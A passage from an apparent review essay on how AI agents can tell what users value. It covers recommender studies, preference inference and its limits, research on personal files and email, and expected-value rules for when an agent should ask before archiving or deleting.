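| 0.9 | 0, because he stays away | 0 |

As Owen reads more, he gets less out of it, and eventually he quits. At p = 0.9, a visit would average 13 articles and leave him 5 units worse off, so his reflective self chooses not to visit. To the publisher, he would look like a devoted reader who stopped visiting without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting with the longest visits always leaves the reader with no benefit.

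Long visits can also be a good sign. If the articles did not tempt Owen's impulsive self but held his real interest for longer, with q at 6/7 instead of 3/4, he would still read seven on average, but his benefit would be 7 instead of 1. The publisher would see the same average in both cases.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which goes wrong because it mistakes their behaviour for their preferences. They add that a well-meaning browser plug-in that re-ranked content based on the user's own activity would have the same problem. So would a personal agent, even though it works for its owner and sells no advertising.

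Some kinds of behaviour can help separate what people value from what they choose. If visits get longer while fewer people turn up, the content is probably moreish. A platform can also insert a pause, since a reader who still wants more will carry on and one who is merely hooked may leave. Even a few surveys can show whether longer visits go with happier users. These methods give some support to defenders of behavioural evidence. But the pause helps only on the assumption that people's choices after it are closer to what they want, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that such conclusions depend on the designer's intuitions and cannot come from the data alone.

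They also assume that the reflective self's wishes are the person's actual preferences. The model shows that how much people use something can differ from how much they benefit from it, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter over two weeks in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for instance by replying, retweeting or lingering for two minutes.

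The team recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the team fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

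The tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm were angrier than the most recent ones by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate difference, and more hostile to the other political side by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about that side. When asked what they wanted to see, people rated the algorithm's tweets barely higher than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political tweets 0.18 lower than the most recent political ones. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm.

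So engagement was a poor guide to what these users said they wanted from politics, but a tolerable guide otherwise. This evidence doesn't support a stronger criticism of the behavioural view, because overall the algorithm did very slightly better than no algorithm.

Milli and colleagues then simulated an alternative to Twitter's selection. They scored each person's roughly twenty tweets 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the person wanted more like them, and kept the top ten. These tweets were happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the ones Twitter selected. They were also less partisan, though the reason is less encouraging.

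The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The pool of tweets was also very small, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of it, so a platform with millions of tweets to choose from might get quite different results.

### Recommending what people wish they wanted

One next step is to train a recommender on the preferences people would like to have. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) did this with news articles in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They showed 898 people 52 articles, presented as social media posts, and asked how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they would ideally want to. Participants also indicated how inclined they were to read each article now or save it for later. The team used these inclinations for 42 of the articles to train programs to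 predict a person's actual and ideal preferences for the other ten.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new people went through the 42 posts, and each received one recommendation, based on either their predicted actual preferences or their predicted ideal preferences, or chosen at random. The two programs often made the same recommendation, so the interesting comparison is among the 2,504 people for whom they differed. For example, the program predicting ideal preferences tended to recommend personal finance tips, while the one predicting actual preferences tended to recommend a post about a paternity scandal.

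| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone eventually read the recommended article, so the later ratings include those from people who had not chosen it. People given the ideal recommendations would also have paid about a fifth more for the service.

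"Better off" here means that people felt better off right after reading one article. Someone who has just read about personal finance may feel virtuous but never save any money, and people may think they ought to say that a worthy article did them good. The experiment was also done in a survey, so it didn't capture how people behave when they are tired and scrolling in bed.

The program inferred the ideals of the 6,488 new people from their responses to other articles, including which ones they wanted to save for later, rather than from direct questions. Such behaviour therefore contains some information about ideals, but the program could use it only because 898 other people had explicitly stated their ideals.

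Researchers have also tested mixed signals outside the laboratory. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes two field experiments with job recommendations, emailed to 102,314 job seekers in March 2022 and 150,000 in June 2023. It judges the designs by job seekers' welfare and considers ranking by a single criterion poorly suited to that goal. After the first experiment, the team still relied mainly on predictions of who would be hired but used people's preferences more directly. The design it considers closest to job seekers' welfare also uses data on which jobs they apply for. The paper does not address ideal selves, but its designers started with welfare in mind and ended up combining several kinds of evidence.

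### Three explanations for the same clicks

These studies leave open whether enough data on a person's behaviour would reveal what they value. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that it would not, at least without further assumptions.

Suppose Owen has time to open only one email each morning, and he always opens the gossip one instead of the one about his savings. The noisy-choice formula from the previous section gives the odds of each choice once we add a "pull" towards the gossip that doesn't depend on how much he values it. The odds then depend only on the sum of how much more he values the gossip email than the savings one and how strong the pull is.

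| Explanation | How much more he values gossip | Pull of gossip | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| He likes gossip and has no interest in savings | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| He cares about his savings, but dreads the subject and finds gossip hard to resist | −5 | 15 | 10 |
| He doesn't mind either way and opens the gossip out of habit | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With β at 1, all three rows give odds of about 22,000 to 1 that Owen opens the gossip rather than the savings email, so he would open the savings email about once in sixty years. Another decade of mail would not help an agent choose between the rows. But the choice matters if Owen asks the agent to get rid of the email he never reads. An agent that accepts the first row will unsubscribe him from the savings updates, but if the second row is right, those are the emails he most needs help with.

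In their general proof, Armstrong and Mindermann use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including biases and mistakes. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. For any set of wants, some planner would still produce this behaviour, because a planner can ignore the wants and produce the behaviour anyway. The behaviour therefore rules out no set of wants, and an observer who acts on a guess can't exclude a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

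When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a set of wants together. Some of the shortest descriptions are absurd. In one, Owen wants to do exactly what he does at every moment and never makes a mistake. In another, he wants nothing but acts the same way. In a third, he wants the opposite of everything he does and always chooses what he wants least.

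A realistic description of a person has to be longer, because it has to include thousands of details about their biases. For example, how much people will pay for goods depends on irrelevant digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Favoring simpler descriptions doesn't even help distinguish a realistic description from one that reverses all the person's wants and adds a planner that reverses them back, since the two are about equally long.

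Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour fits any set of wants, though they call the proof trivial. Their argument about simplicity depends on using a "reasonable" computer language. They conjecture that the realistic description is longer than the absurd ones, and support this with evidence about human psychology. In practice, no engineer would build an agent that seriously considered whether Owen gets everything backwards. The rows in the table are harder to dismiss, because each is something a sensible friend might say about him.

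### Ways out

Friends do judge whether a person's choices reflect their values, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what mistakes they tend to make, which they call normative assumptions. One example is that hardly anyone is indifferent to being poor in old age. They recommend finding a small set of such assumptions and inferring the rest from data. Language models have probably learned many of them from human writing. If so, they have learned particular people's versions, since psychologists have found that Americans and Indians systematically differ in how they explain the same behaviour.

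One approach is to assume that people make specific mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman wrote programs that allow for known biases, such as giving too much weight to the present, and infer the bias and the preference together. This works only if the bias shows in the person's behaviour. If Owen ignores the savings email every morning but once set up a monthly transfer to a savings account, the transfer is evidence that he cares about saving and that something else keeps him away from the email. The program also has to allow for the right mistake. If Owen avoids the email out of dread, a program that allows only for impatience could misinterpret his behaviour.

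**An agent can learn people's mistakes from data.** Armstrong and Mindermann call one such method a promising first try. It starts from the noisy-choice model, then adjusts the planner to fit someone who errs systematically. It works only if people are fairly close to that starting model. The alternative is to learn from people whose wants are already known. The news recommender trained by Khambatta and colleagues did something like this with 898 people. It relied on ideals and responses being related in the same way for new readers as for those people.

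Another approach is to combine behaviour with statements. In earlier work that Milli and colleagues describe, a program learns from passive engagement only to the extent that the engagement agrees with what users say they want. This requires at least some statements and reasons to trust them. The proof applies to statements too, since answering is also behaviour, and embarrassment could lead Owen to say that he cares about his savings. Favouring statements over clicks means assuming that a considered answer is nearer the truth than a click at breakfast, an assumption most people would accept.

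Some wrong assumptions do more harm than others. Skalse and Abate study the problem generally in several papers, including *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). Simple cases can be worked out by hand. Suppose Owen feels no pull and the program's only error is to set β at half its true value, treating his choices as half as reliable as they are. Its estimate of how much he prefers one email to another will then be double the true amount, but it will still rank the emails correctly.

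A mistake about the pull is worse. Suppose the second row of the table is true, but the program assumes a pull of 8 when the real one is 15. It subtracts 8 from 10 and concludes that Owen values gossip more by 2, when he values his savings more by 5. Each further morning of data increases its confidence in the wrong answer. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly warn that a program with the wrong model of someone's wants can make disastrous decisions with high confidence. A small error in the pull would have done no damage here, but only because the two possibilities in Owen's case are far apart. If he valued his savings only slightly more than the gossip, a slight error would be enough to reverse the answer.

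### When stated ideals mislead

An agent cannot always fall back on what people say they want on reflection. Ekstrand and Willemsen allow that some people don't know what they want, and that their behaviour is then the better guide. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values.

Ideals also leave things out. In the news experiment, people enjoyed the articles from the ideal program less, and enjoyment is surely part of a good life. If Owen told his agent about the person he would like to be, he might describe someone who reads only about pensions, but he would be worse off if his inbox contained nothing else. Kleinberg and colleagues make a related point about regret. A platform could eliminate regretted use by driving everyone away, but their reflective reader would then lose the four articles he does want. A reader may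 benefit most when some regret remains.

People can also sincerely want things that are bad for them or for others. The tweets the Twitter users asked for were less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because fewer came from the other political side. They contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other. Other researchers had found the opposite on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced the bias towards people's own racial or religious group. People may endorse political loyalty when they stop and think.

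Milli and colleagues tried a variation of the ranking that broke ties between tweets that users wanted equally by favouring the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced the hostility towards the other side that people saw, without showing them more tweets from their own side. The researchers supplied the preference for less hostility, since the users had been indifferent between the tied tweets.

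## The view that importance lies in the owner's relation to an item

A third view holds that a document or message is important because of its part in the owner's life, and that the item itself often shows no sign of this. The swimming-club bulletin, for example, matters to Ruth only because her father ran the club. Every subscriber gets the same text from the same sender, and in almost any other mailbox it would be junk.

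Most of the evidence comes from personal information management, the study of how people keep, organise, find and discard their own documents, mail and photos. Researchers visit people's offices and homes and ask why things are where they are.

### Desks, shelves and briefcases

In one of the earliest studies, published in 1983, Thomas Malone interviewed professional and clerical workers about how they arranged their offices. He found that they used piles of paper partly to remind themselves of things to do. If a colleague tried to help by filing such a pile by subject, the papers would be easier to find, but their owner would be more likely to forget the tasks.

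Kwasnik (1991), in *The Importance of Factors that are not Document Attributes*, asked eight university teachers to show her around their offices and then to sort a day's mail while thinking aloud. She analyzed everything they said about where things went and why. Some of their rules did not depend on what an item was about. Seldom-used books, for example, went on a top shelf, and letters that needed an immediate answer went into a briefcase.

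*The User-Subjective Approach to Personal Information Management Systems* (Bergman, Beyth-Marom and Nachmias, 2003) added up Kwasnik's figures. About 30% of the attributes people mentioned concerned the document itself, such as its author, form or topic, and 70% concerned their dealings with it. This probably overstates the difference, because the 70% includes what people planned to do with a document, which often follows from what it is, as when someone plans to pay a bill. Kwasnik's own conclusion was more moderate: a document's visible attributes were necessary to explain where it went, but not sufficient.

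Computer files followed a similar pattern. Barreau and Nardi (1995) compared Barreau's interviews with seven managers and Nardi's with fifteen Macintosh users, most of them Apple employees. Both groups had "ephemeral" files that they needed only briefly, such as memos and to-do lists, "working" files for current projects, and "archived" files from finished ones. They tended to leave ephemeral files where they would notice them. Some Macintosh users put icons near the trash can as a reminder to delete them later. One man removed the colour from the icons of old versions but left them on his desktop until he was sure he could do without them.

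Some ephemeral files stayed around much longer than their owners intended because a colleague was slow to reply. An agent might mistake a two-month-old memo for a leftover from a finished job when the owner is still waiting for an answer.

### Why an inbox fills up

Whittaker and Sidner (1996), in *Email Overload*, interviewed 20 office workers at the software company Lotus and analysed the mailboxes of 18 of them. The inboxes held well over a thousand messages on average, and typically about half of a person's stored mail. Whittaker and Sidner had begun with a simple model of how email should work, in which a person reads each message once and then answers, files or deletes it, so that the inbox contains only a few new messages.

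People left messages in their inboxes because they had not finished with them. Some messages required days of work, some were long documents to read later, and some belonged to conversations still awaiting someone else's reply. People also kept messages when they could not yet tell whether they mattered. One woman who had just started a new job kept messages about servers that she did not understand, and they were useful when she later had to give a presentation. Another person liked having unread mail to hand because, if the sender phoned about it, they could read it during the call and pretend to have read it already.

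An unread message was often one that somebody meant to read, and an unfiled message was no less important than a filed one. Five people had tried moving unfinished business into a special folder, and four gave up because they forgot to look in it. The fifth made it work by rearranging her mail program so that the folder appeared directly above her new messages. An agent that clears an inbox by filing everything would be using an approach that mostly failed for these people. The Lotus workers disliked the idea of automatic filing for much the same reason. They wanted to see what had arrived and worried about not knowing where a message had gone.

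The meaning of an old message also depended on whose inbox it was in. The five people who filed every day had about 43 messages in their inboxes, and only 5% of these were over three months old. The six who never filed had about 3,100, and more than half were over three months old. An old message in a daily filer's inbox is probably there for a reason, but an agent can infer almost nothing from finding one in the inbox of someone who never files.

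An agent can't easily tell which type of person its owner is, though. *Revisiting Whittaker & Sidner's "Email Overload" Ten Years Later* (2006) examined 600 mailboxes at a high-tech company and found little sign of distinct strategies, and most people fell somewhere in the middle. Inboxes were about the same size as in 1996, but archives had grown tenfold. Directly measuring the owner's habits, such as how long she usually keeps messages in her inbox, would be more reliable.

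### The user-subjective approach

Bergman, Beyth-Marom and Nachmias turned findings like these into a design theory they call the user-subjective approach. A library has to organise books for strangers, so it relies on attributes that anyone can check, such as author and title. In a personal collection, the person who stores an item will also look for it, so a system can use attributes that make sense only to her.

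One part of the owner's relation to an item is the project or topic she connects it with. A bookmark for a page about the caves at Roquefort might belong under "Trip to France" for one person, "Geology Course" for another and "Food" for a third. An agent that searches by similarity of meaning would probably place the page in the same spot for all three, because it would compare the same text. Under this view, systems should also keep an item's context, meaning what else the owner was working with, what she thought about the item and where she left off.

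The remaining attribute is importance, which on this account the owner gives to an item and isn't in the item itself. Bergman and colleagues propose that important items should be easy to see and reach, and that unimportant ones should be less noticeable. This works for a tax return but badly for Ruth, who values the bulletin and would rather not look at it. Research on office work mostly treats importance as what a person needs to see or find again, which is narrower than what they would endorse on reflection.

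The approach leaves room for evidence from behaviour. Its inventors suggest that a system could treat recently or frequently used items as important, and could shrink or fade files that nobody had opened for a period set by the owner. They would not have it delete those files, because of what they call the "deletion paradox". Unimportant files take up the owner's attention, but she has to attend to each one to find out that it is unimportant. This is why people put off clearing out their files, and why an agent that offers to do it is attractive. Such an agent gets around the paradox only if it can judge the files' importance for her.

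### Between keeping and deleting

Bergman, Tucker and colleagues (2009), in *It's Not That Important*, tested the idea of making files less noticeable. In an earlier questionnaire, 79% of 84 computer users said they had found a way to get unimportant files out of sight without deleting them. For example, 61% had moved files to a CD or other external storage, and 40% used a general archive folder.

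The team built a program called GrayArea, which added a grey strip to the bottom of a folder for files that the owner did not think important but might want one day. They asked 96 volunteers to clean up two of their own folders, one with the strip and one without, and got back records of what 78 of them did.

| | Left in place | Moved to the grey strip | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the strip | 80% | | 20% |
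| With the strip | 67% | 23% | 10% |

People deleted half as many files when they could move them to the strip instead. This suggests that about half of what people delete in an ordinary clean-up is files they would rather keep, but out of sight. Most people (81%) said that moving a file to the strip was easier than deciding to delete it, while 3% said the opposite.

The instructions told people what the strip was for, which may have encouraged them to use it. The program also worked on a simulation of each folder, and the volunteers knew that their real files were safe. They might have deleted even less if their real files had been at risk.

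An owner who tells an agent to delete something may therefore be choosing between the only two options that came to mind. If Ruth's agent moved the old bulletins to a folder she never had to open, she would get a clear inbox and could still change her mind. The agent could do the same with the shoe-shop promotions, so it wouldn't need to know which newsletter was the exception. It would still have to decide whether to unsubscribe, because Ruth couldn't go back to issues she never received.

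### Keeping by neglect

People keep many things at home without ever deciding to. In *Rethinking Personal Digital Archiving, Part 1*, Marshall (2008) describes the usual method as "benign neglect". People put printed photos in a shoebox and expect to find them there when they want them. When they buy a new computer, many copy the whole documents folder from the old one. A file can last through four computers this way without its owner ever thinking about it.

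People also avoid deleting things they have thought about. Bergman, Tucker and colleagues explain this with prospect theory, which describes how people make risky decisions. Keeping a file is the default, and deleting it creates a small chance of a loss. People tend to overestimate small chances and to mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains, so a slight risk of needing the file outweighs the benefit of a tidier folder. On this account, a person may look at a file, decide to keep it, and still not care about it.

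What people say about their files can be just as misleading. For *The Long Term Fate of Our Digital Belongings* (2007), Marshall, Bly and Brun-Cottan interviewed twelve people at home. One man said he wouldn't be badly off if he got rid of all 11,230 emails in his inbox. When the researchers went through some of the older ones with him, they found that he had deliberately kept some because they reminded him of people and events he would otherwise forget. An agent that took him at his word would have deleted them. Marshall suspects that people hesitate to call a digital file valuable because they half expect to lose it.

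Marshall and colleagues concluded that the worth of a digital item depended on several things, including how much work had gone into it, how much emotion it evoked and how hard it would be to replace. Several people cared less about their music than about their photos and documents because they could buy or download the music again. But effort did not guarantee lasting value. One student was delighted to find what she thought was her "bird CD", an old assignment she said she never wanted to throw away because she had spent so much time on it. When it turned out to be a different disc, she said she didn't really need the assignment any more.

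An agent told to free up space might start by deleting duplicates. A performance artist in these interviews had copied her favourite pictures from a photo shoot to share with men she was dating, to edit, to back up and to publish online. Marshall counts at least four file names and six places for these pictures, and thinks there may have been more than a dozen versions of a picture she liked, which differed in resolution, format and editing. A program that kept only the largest file might delete the version she had spent an evening retouching. Treating the copies as redundant would also be a mistake because people often copy what they value, and a photo with twelve versions is probably one of her favourites.

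An item's worth can change while the item stays the same. Marshall points out that an ordinary snapshot may become precious when the person in it dies, or disposable after a painful divorce. This is hard for any system that stores conclusions about its owner. A staleness rating like the one in Shaikh and colleagues' general user model suits an interest that fades over months. But a death can change the meaning of every photo in a folder overnight, and a system that doesn't connect the news to the photos will go on treating them as ordinary snapshots.

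### Hoarders, minimalists and what a kept file shows

People also differ greatly in how much they keep. New Atlas reports on a study of 20 people that identified four types of digital hoarder, including those who keep nearly everything "just in case". Others delete whatever they can. These differences affect what an agent can learn from someone keeping a file.

Suppose two people each receive 100 files, value 20 of them, and always keep those 20. The minimalist deletes nine out of ten of the rest and has 28 files left, so there is a 71% chance that she values any given file on her computer. The hoarder deletes only one in twenty of the rest and has 96 files left, so the chance is 21%, compared with 20% if he had deleted nothing. An agent could estimate how selective its owner is from the contents of the trash and the rate at which files disappear. If it used an average for all users instead,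 it would be too confident that the hoarder values a given file, and it would not be careful enough with the minimalist's files.

Someone with 40,000 concert recordings may value every one, so the size of a collection does not prove that its owner is indifferent to it. *Everyone has their reasons for curating the data* treats data hoarding as a form of curation, in which people select and look after items as archivists do.

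An agent could avoid all these judgements by never deleting anything, but earlier research cited in Vitale's *Personal data curation in the cloud age* shows that people have to be somewhat selective if their archives are to keep their value over time. Marshall says that deleting things gives people a sense of control, even if they do it rarely and badly. She doubts that people could live with a system that kept everything, including photos from before a divorce.

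People also disagree about how much of this work they would hand over. Vitale, Odom and McGrenere showed 16 people videos of five imaginary tools for deciding what to keep. The tools differed in how much they automated and how aggressively they discarded things. Some participants wanted to make every decision themselves, and others welcomed more automation. Reactions to a video are weak evidence of what people would do with a real tool, but they suggest that no single default would suit everyone.

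### How far the regularities go

Defenders of behavioural evidence can accept most of these findings and still argue that an agent will usually be right. Barreau and Nardi concluded that old information is generally not useful, after finding that the people they studied kept little archived information. They suspected that researchers overrate archives because researchers need them for their own work. An agent that put aside last year's memos would seldom upset anyone in those offices. Gmail's Priority Inbox used regularities in email to predict which messages a person would act on.

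Some of the evidence for the relation view also supports its opponents. Marshall says people show what they value by copying a file, renaming it, emailing it to themselves or sharing it with a friend. If so, they leave traces of their relation to the file that an agent can read. The agent may also be able to count the intermediate drafts of a document and see that somebody worked on it for months, and it can recognise a downloaded song that would be easy to replace.

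Kwasnik tested this more directly. After interviewing eight people, she wrote rules for where each of them put things, then returned to four of them and tried to sort several days' worth of their mail and papers as they would have. Almost two-thirds of her 106 attempts were correct, and in almost half of all attempts she succeeded by applying a general rule. Personal filing is therefore far from arbitrary, and an outsider can learn much of it. People also gave fairly similar kinds of reasons for where they put things, which should help an agent with a new owner.

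This success rate would be too low for an agent that deletes things. The Lotus workers received 49 messages a day on average, and at Kwasnik's rate an agent would get about 17 of them at least partly wrong. But she worked from only two sessions with each person. When she lacked the information to sort an item correctly, it was most often because something had happened since the interview. An agent that reads the owner's mail every day would learn of many of these events, such as a cancelled project or a change of job.

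Language models have strengthened this case considerably because they can read an item together with the records around it, such as Ruth's bulletin and the eulogy. When there is a written record of the owner's relation to an item, the relation view and the behavioural view may both imply that the agent should read more widely before acting.

They still differ over relations that leave no record. Many of the Lotus workers' reasons for keeping a message were intentions, such as meaning to read it on a quiet afternoon, and people rarely write these down. We can't tell from Kwasnik's rules how much of this an agent could infer from records alone, because she based them partly on what the owners told her as they walked her round their offices and explained what each pile was for.

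## The view that the agent should ask

The last of the four views recommends that an agent stop searching and ask when a person's intentions aren't recorded anywhere. Knowing when to ask is difficult, because an agent that asks about everything leaves its owner to do the work.

### Details that no record contains

Suppose Ruth tells her agent to book dinner for four on Friday. Her past reservations may show that she likes an early table and avoids seafood places, but they can't show that one of the guests has just given up drinking, because Ruth learned that in a corridor conversation. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, classes the context of the current occasion as an ask-only detail.

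Agents will probably close some of this gap as they gain access to more of people's lives, but no record can contain a decision that Ruth hasn't made yet.

### Preferences that form when someone has to choose

Psychologists have evidence that this happens often. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, a review from 1995, describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. They offered gamblers pairs of bets like this one, in chips worth 25 cents each:

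- The safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

The safe bet and the long shot were each worth nine chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. Later the gamblers named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot, so it is unclear which bet they preferred.

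Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to discredit this result. They listed thirteen possible flaws and designed experiments to deal with them, but the reversals remained. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. People can evidently settle on a preference with enough practice.

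In another example, people compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked that one. Other people saw the same figures with one missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% of them would have picked the programme that saved more lives. According to Slovic, choosing makes people look for a good reason, and saving lives is a very good one, while filling in a number makes them weigh amounts.

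He concludes that people often construct a preference while someone is eliciting it, instead of reading it off a "master list" in their heads. He applies this to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. What should happen to her father's bulletin may well be a decision of this kind for Ruth, though her choice of coffee is not. If so, an agent can't infer her preference correctly, because she doesn't have one until she faces the question. Simon (2008) adds that people change their preferences while deciding. *AcCoRD* (2026) criticises earlier tests of agents for assuming that a user's preferences stay the same throughout a task.

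### Who gets to decide

Suppose the agent did find the eulogy and correctly inferred that Ruth would want the bulletin moved out of sight. She might still object to a program settling how she deals with her father's death. On this view, a person has standing to decide how others understand her, and an agent that guesses without asking her takes this away even when it guesses correctly.

Doctors have faced a similar problem. The philosopher MacLean, discussed by Slovic, wrote about the change from doctors deciding for patients to patients having primary responsibility, with the doctor as adviser. The newer arrangement respects the patient's autonomy. But MacLean pointed out that if patients form their preferences while the doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to create those preferences. He thought doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, which takes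 more conversation than usual.

This argument is strongest for personal matters. Hardly anyone feels wronged when an agent correctly guesses that they don't want a shoe-shop promotion.

### How sure the agent must be

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gave a rule for acting under uncertainty. Horvitz's program LookOut read the email a person had open and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or filled in an appointment.

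Let p be the probability that the owner wants an action. Call the benefit of acting rightly the gain and the harm of acting wrongly the loss, both measured against doing nothing. The expected benefit of acting is

p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

which is positive only if p is greater than

p* = loss / (loss + gain)

Suppose tidying away an unwanted message is worth 1 to Ruth. If the agent wrongly archives a message, she loses 4 because she has to find it. If it wrongly deletes one for good, she loses 999. Now suppose the agent handles 10,000 messages and is right about 99% of them.

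| | Gain | Loss | p* | Wrong actions | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 100 | 9,900 − 400 = 9,500 |
| Delete for good | 1 | 999 | 0.999 | 100 | 9,900 − 99,900 = −90,000 |

The agent makes 100 mistakes in either case, but Ruth can recover from those in the first. Even an agent that was right 99.9% of the time would permanently delete ten messages she wanted, and losing them would cancel out the benefit of deleting the other 9,990.

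The rule works only if the agent's estimates are accurate. An agent that took thirty-six unopened bulletins as proof of indifference would set p very high and pass the test. It also has to estimate the loss, which is small for a promotion and large for the bulletin, and it can't tell which it faces without knowing what the bulletin means to Ruth. Horvitz let users set the values or thresholds themselves, which helps with kinds of action but not with a single exceptional message.

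### Adding the cost of a question

Asking a question also has a downside, which *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) represents as a penalty, c. The agent works out how good its best action would be, on average, once it had the answer, and subtracts how good its best action is now. It asks only if the difference is greater than c.

If Ruth answers a yes-or-no question correctly and the agent acts only when she says yes, asking is worth p × gain − c. Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above c/gain, and better than acting at once when p is below 1 − c/loss.

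If a question places a burden of 0.1 on Ruth, the agent should ask before archiving when p is between 0.1 and 0.975, and before deleting when p is between 0.1 and 0.9999. At 99% certainty, it should archive without asking but ask before it deletes. If she is in a meeting and the burden rises to 0.5, the ranges shrink to 0.5–0.875 for archiving and 0.5–0.9995 for deleting. If the burden is more than 1, it outweighs the benefit of tidying, and the agent should leave alone anything it isn't sure enough to act on.

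Horvitz also recommended doing less when in doubt. If LookOut could not work out which day an email referred to, it showed the whole week. An agent that archives instead of deleting does something similar and will need to ask far fewer questions.

Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, recommending flights and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the method relies on the language model to supply the possibilities and their probabilities. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) shows that a question has no information value if its answer would change nothing. So an agent that never considers that someone might treasure a newsletter she doesn't open will see no point in asking about it, and may fail to ask in the cases where it is most wrong. However, the paper counts authorization among the things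 an answer can change, which gives an agent a reason to ask for permission even when it is sure.

### Helping people work out what they want

If a person hasn't yet formed a preference, asking about it may only get the answer "I don't know". *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that agents should help people form preferences as well as ask about them. A shopper can say how much she wants to spend if asked, but she may need to see examples before she knows which neckline she likes, and an explanation before she can choose between viscose and lyocell.

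In one study, 25 people imagined buying a sweater and considered ten features. For each one, they could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone needed help with at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Any answer that wasn't blank counted as a preference, so some people may have written something just because there was a box to fill in.

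The team then tested five language models on simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books, with 100 shoppers in each category. They based each shopper on a real person's history, and the correct item was the last one that person had bought or rated highly. The agent had five turns of conversation and then recommended five items. The shopper picked one, using only the preferences she had formed by then.

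Claude Sonnet 4.6 led shoppers to the correct item 94.3% of the time when it had all their preferences from the start, and 27.6% of the time when it had to draw them out. No model got above 56% in any category. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% with shoppers who could answer any question, and 27.7% with those who sometimes needed examples or explanations. A fifth of its questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said clearly. None of the models explained a technical feature without being asked.

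In the test most relevant to the dispute with the behavioural view, two of the models could also search the shopper's past purchases or ratings.

| Correct item chosen | gpt-oss-120b | With history | GPT-4.1 mini | With history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 26% | 18% | 42% | 34% |
| Films | 23% | 16% | 46% | 24% |
| Books | 8% | 6% | 20% | 14% |

Both models did worse with the history in every category, though only GPT-4.1 mini's drop on films is clearly too large to be chance. They also drew out fewer preferences in conversation, so they may have been relying on the history instead of talking to the shopper. The best current models are far ahead of both and might make better use of the same history. But GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers replaced the agents' descriptions of example items with complete ones.

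The simulation doesn't quite test constructed preferences in Slovic's sense, because the researchers fixed the right item before the conversation began and the shopper had to discover it. Ruth's decision about the bulletin might not have a right answer to discover.

An agent that asks people to describe what they want may also be asking the wrong kind of question. In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), as few as two choices predicted people's preferences as well as the instructions they wrote. People often mistook the less accurate method for the better one and picked it. This partly supports the behavioural view, but an agent can also ask by offering a choice. For example, it could ask Ruth whether to unsubscribe or to move the bulletins to a folder she never sees.

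### What questions cost

Interruptions take time, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the harm they do depends on when they come. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) measured the burden of questions on simulated customers. Each question counted as one unit of burden, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable, for instance because the agent could have looked up the answer. Limiting agents to between one and three questions reduced the burden by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the success they had with unlimited questions. This is encouraging for the view that agents should ask, but these agents asked only about three questions per task even without a limit, and a mailbox of 10,000 messages could raise hundreds.

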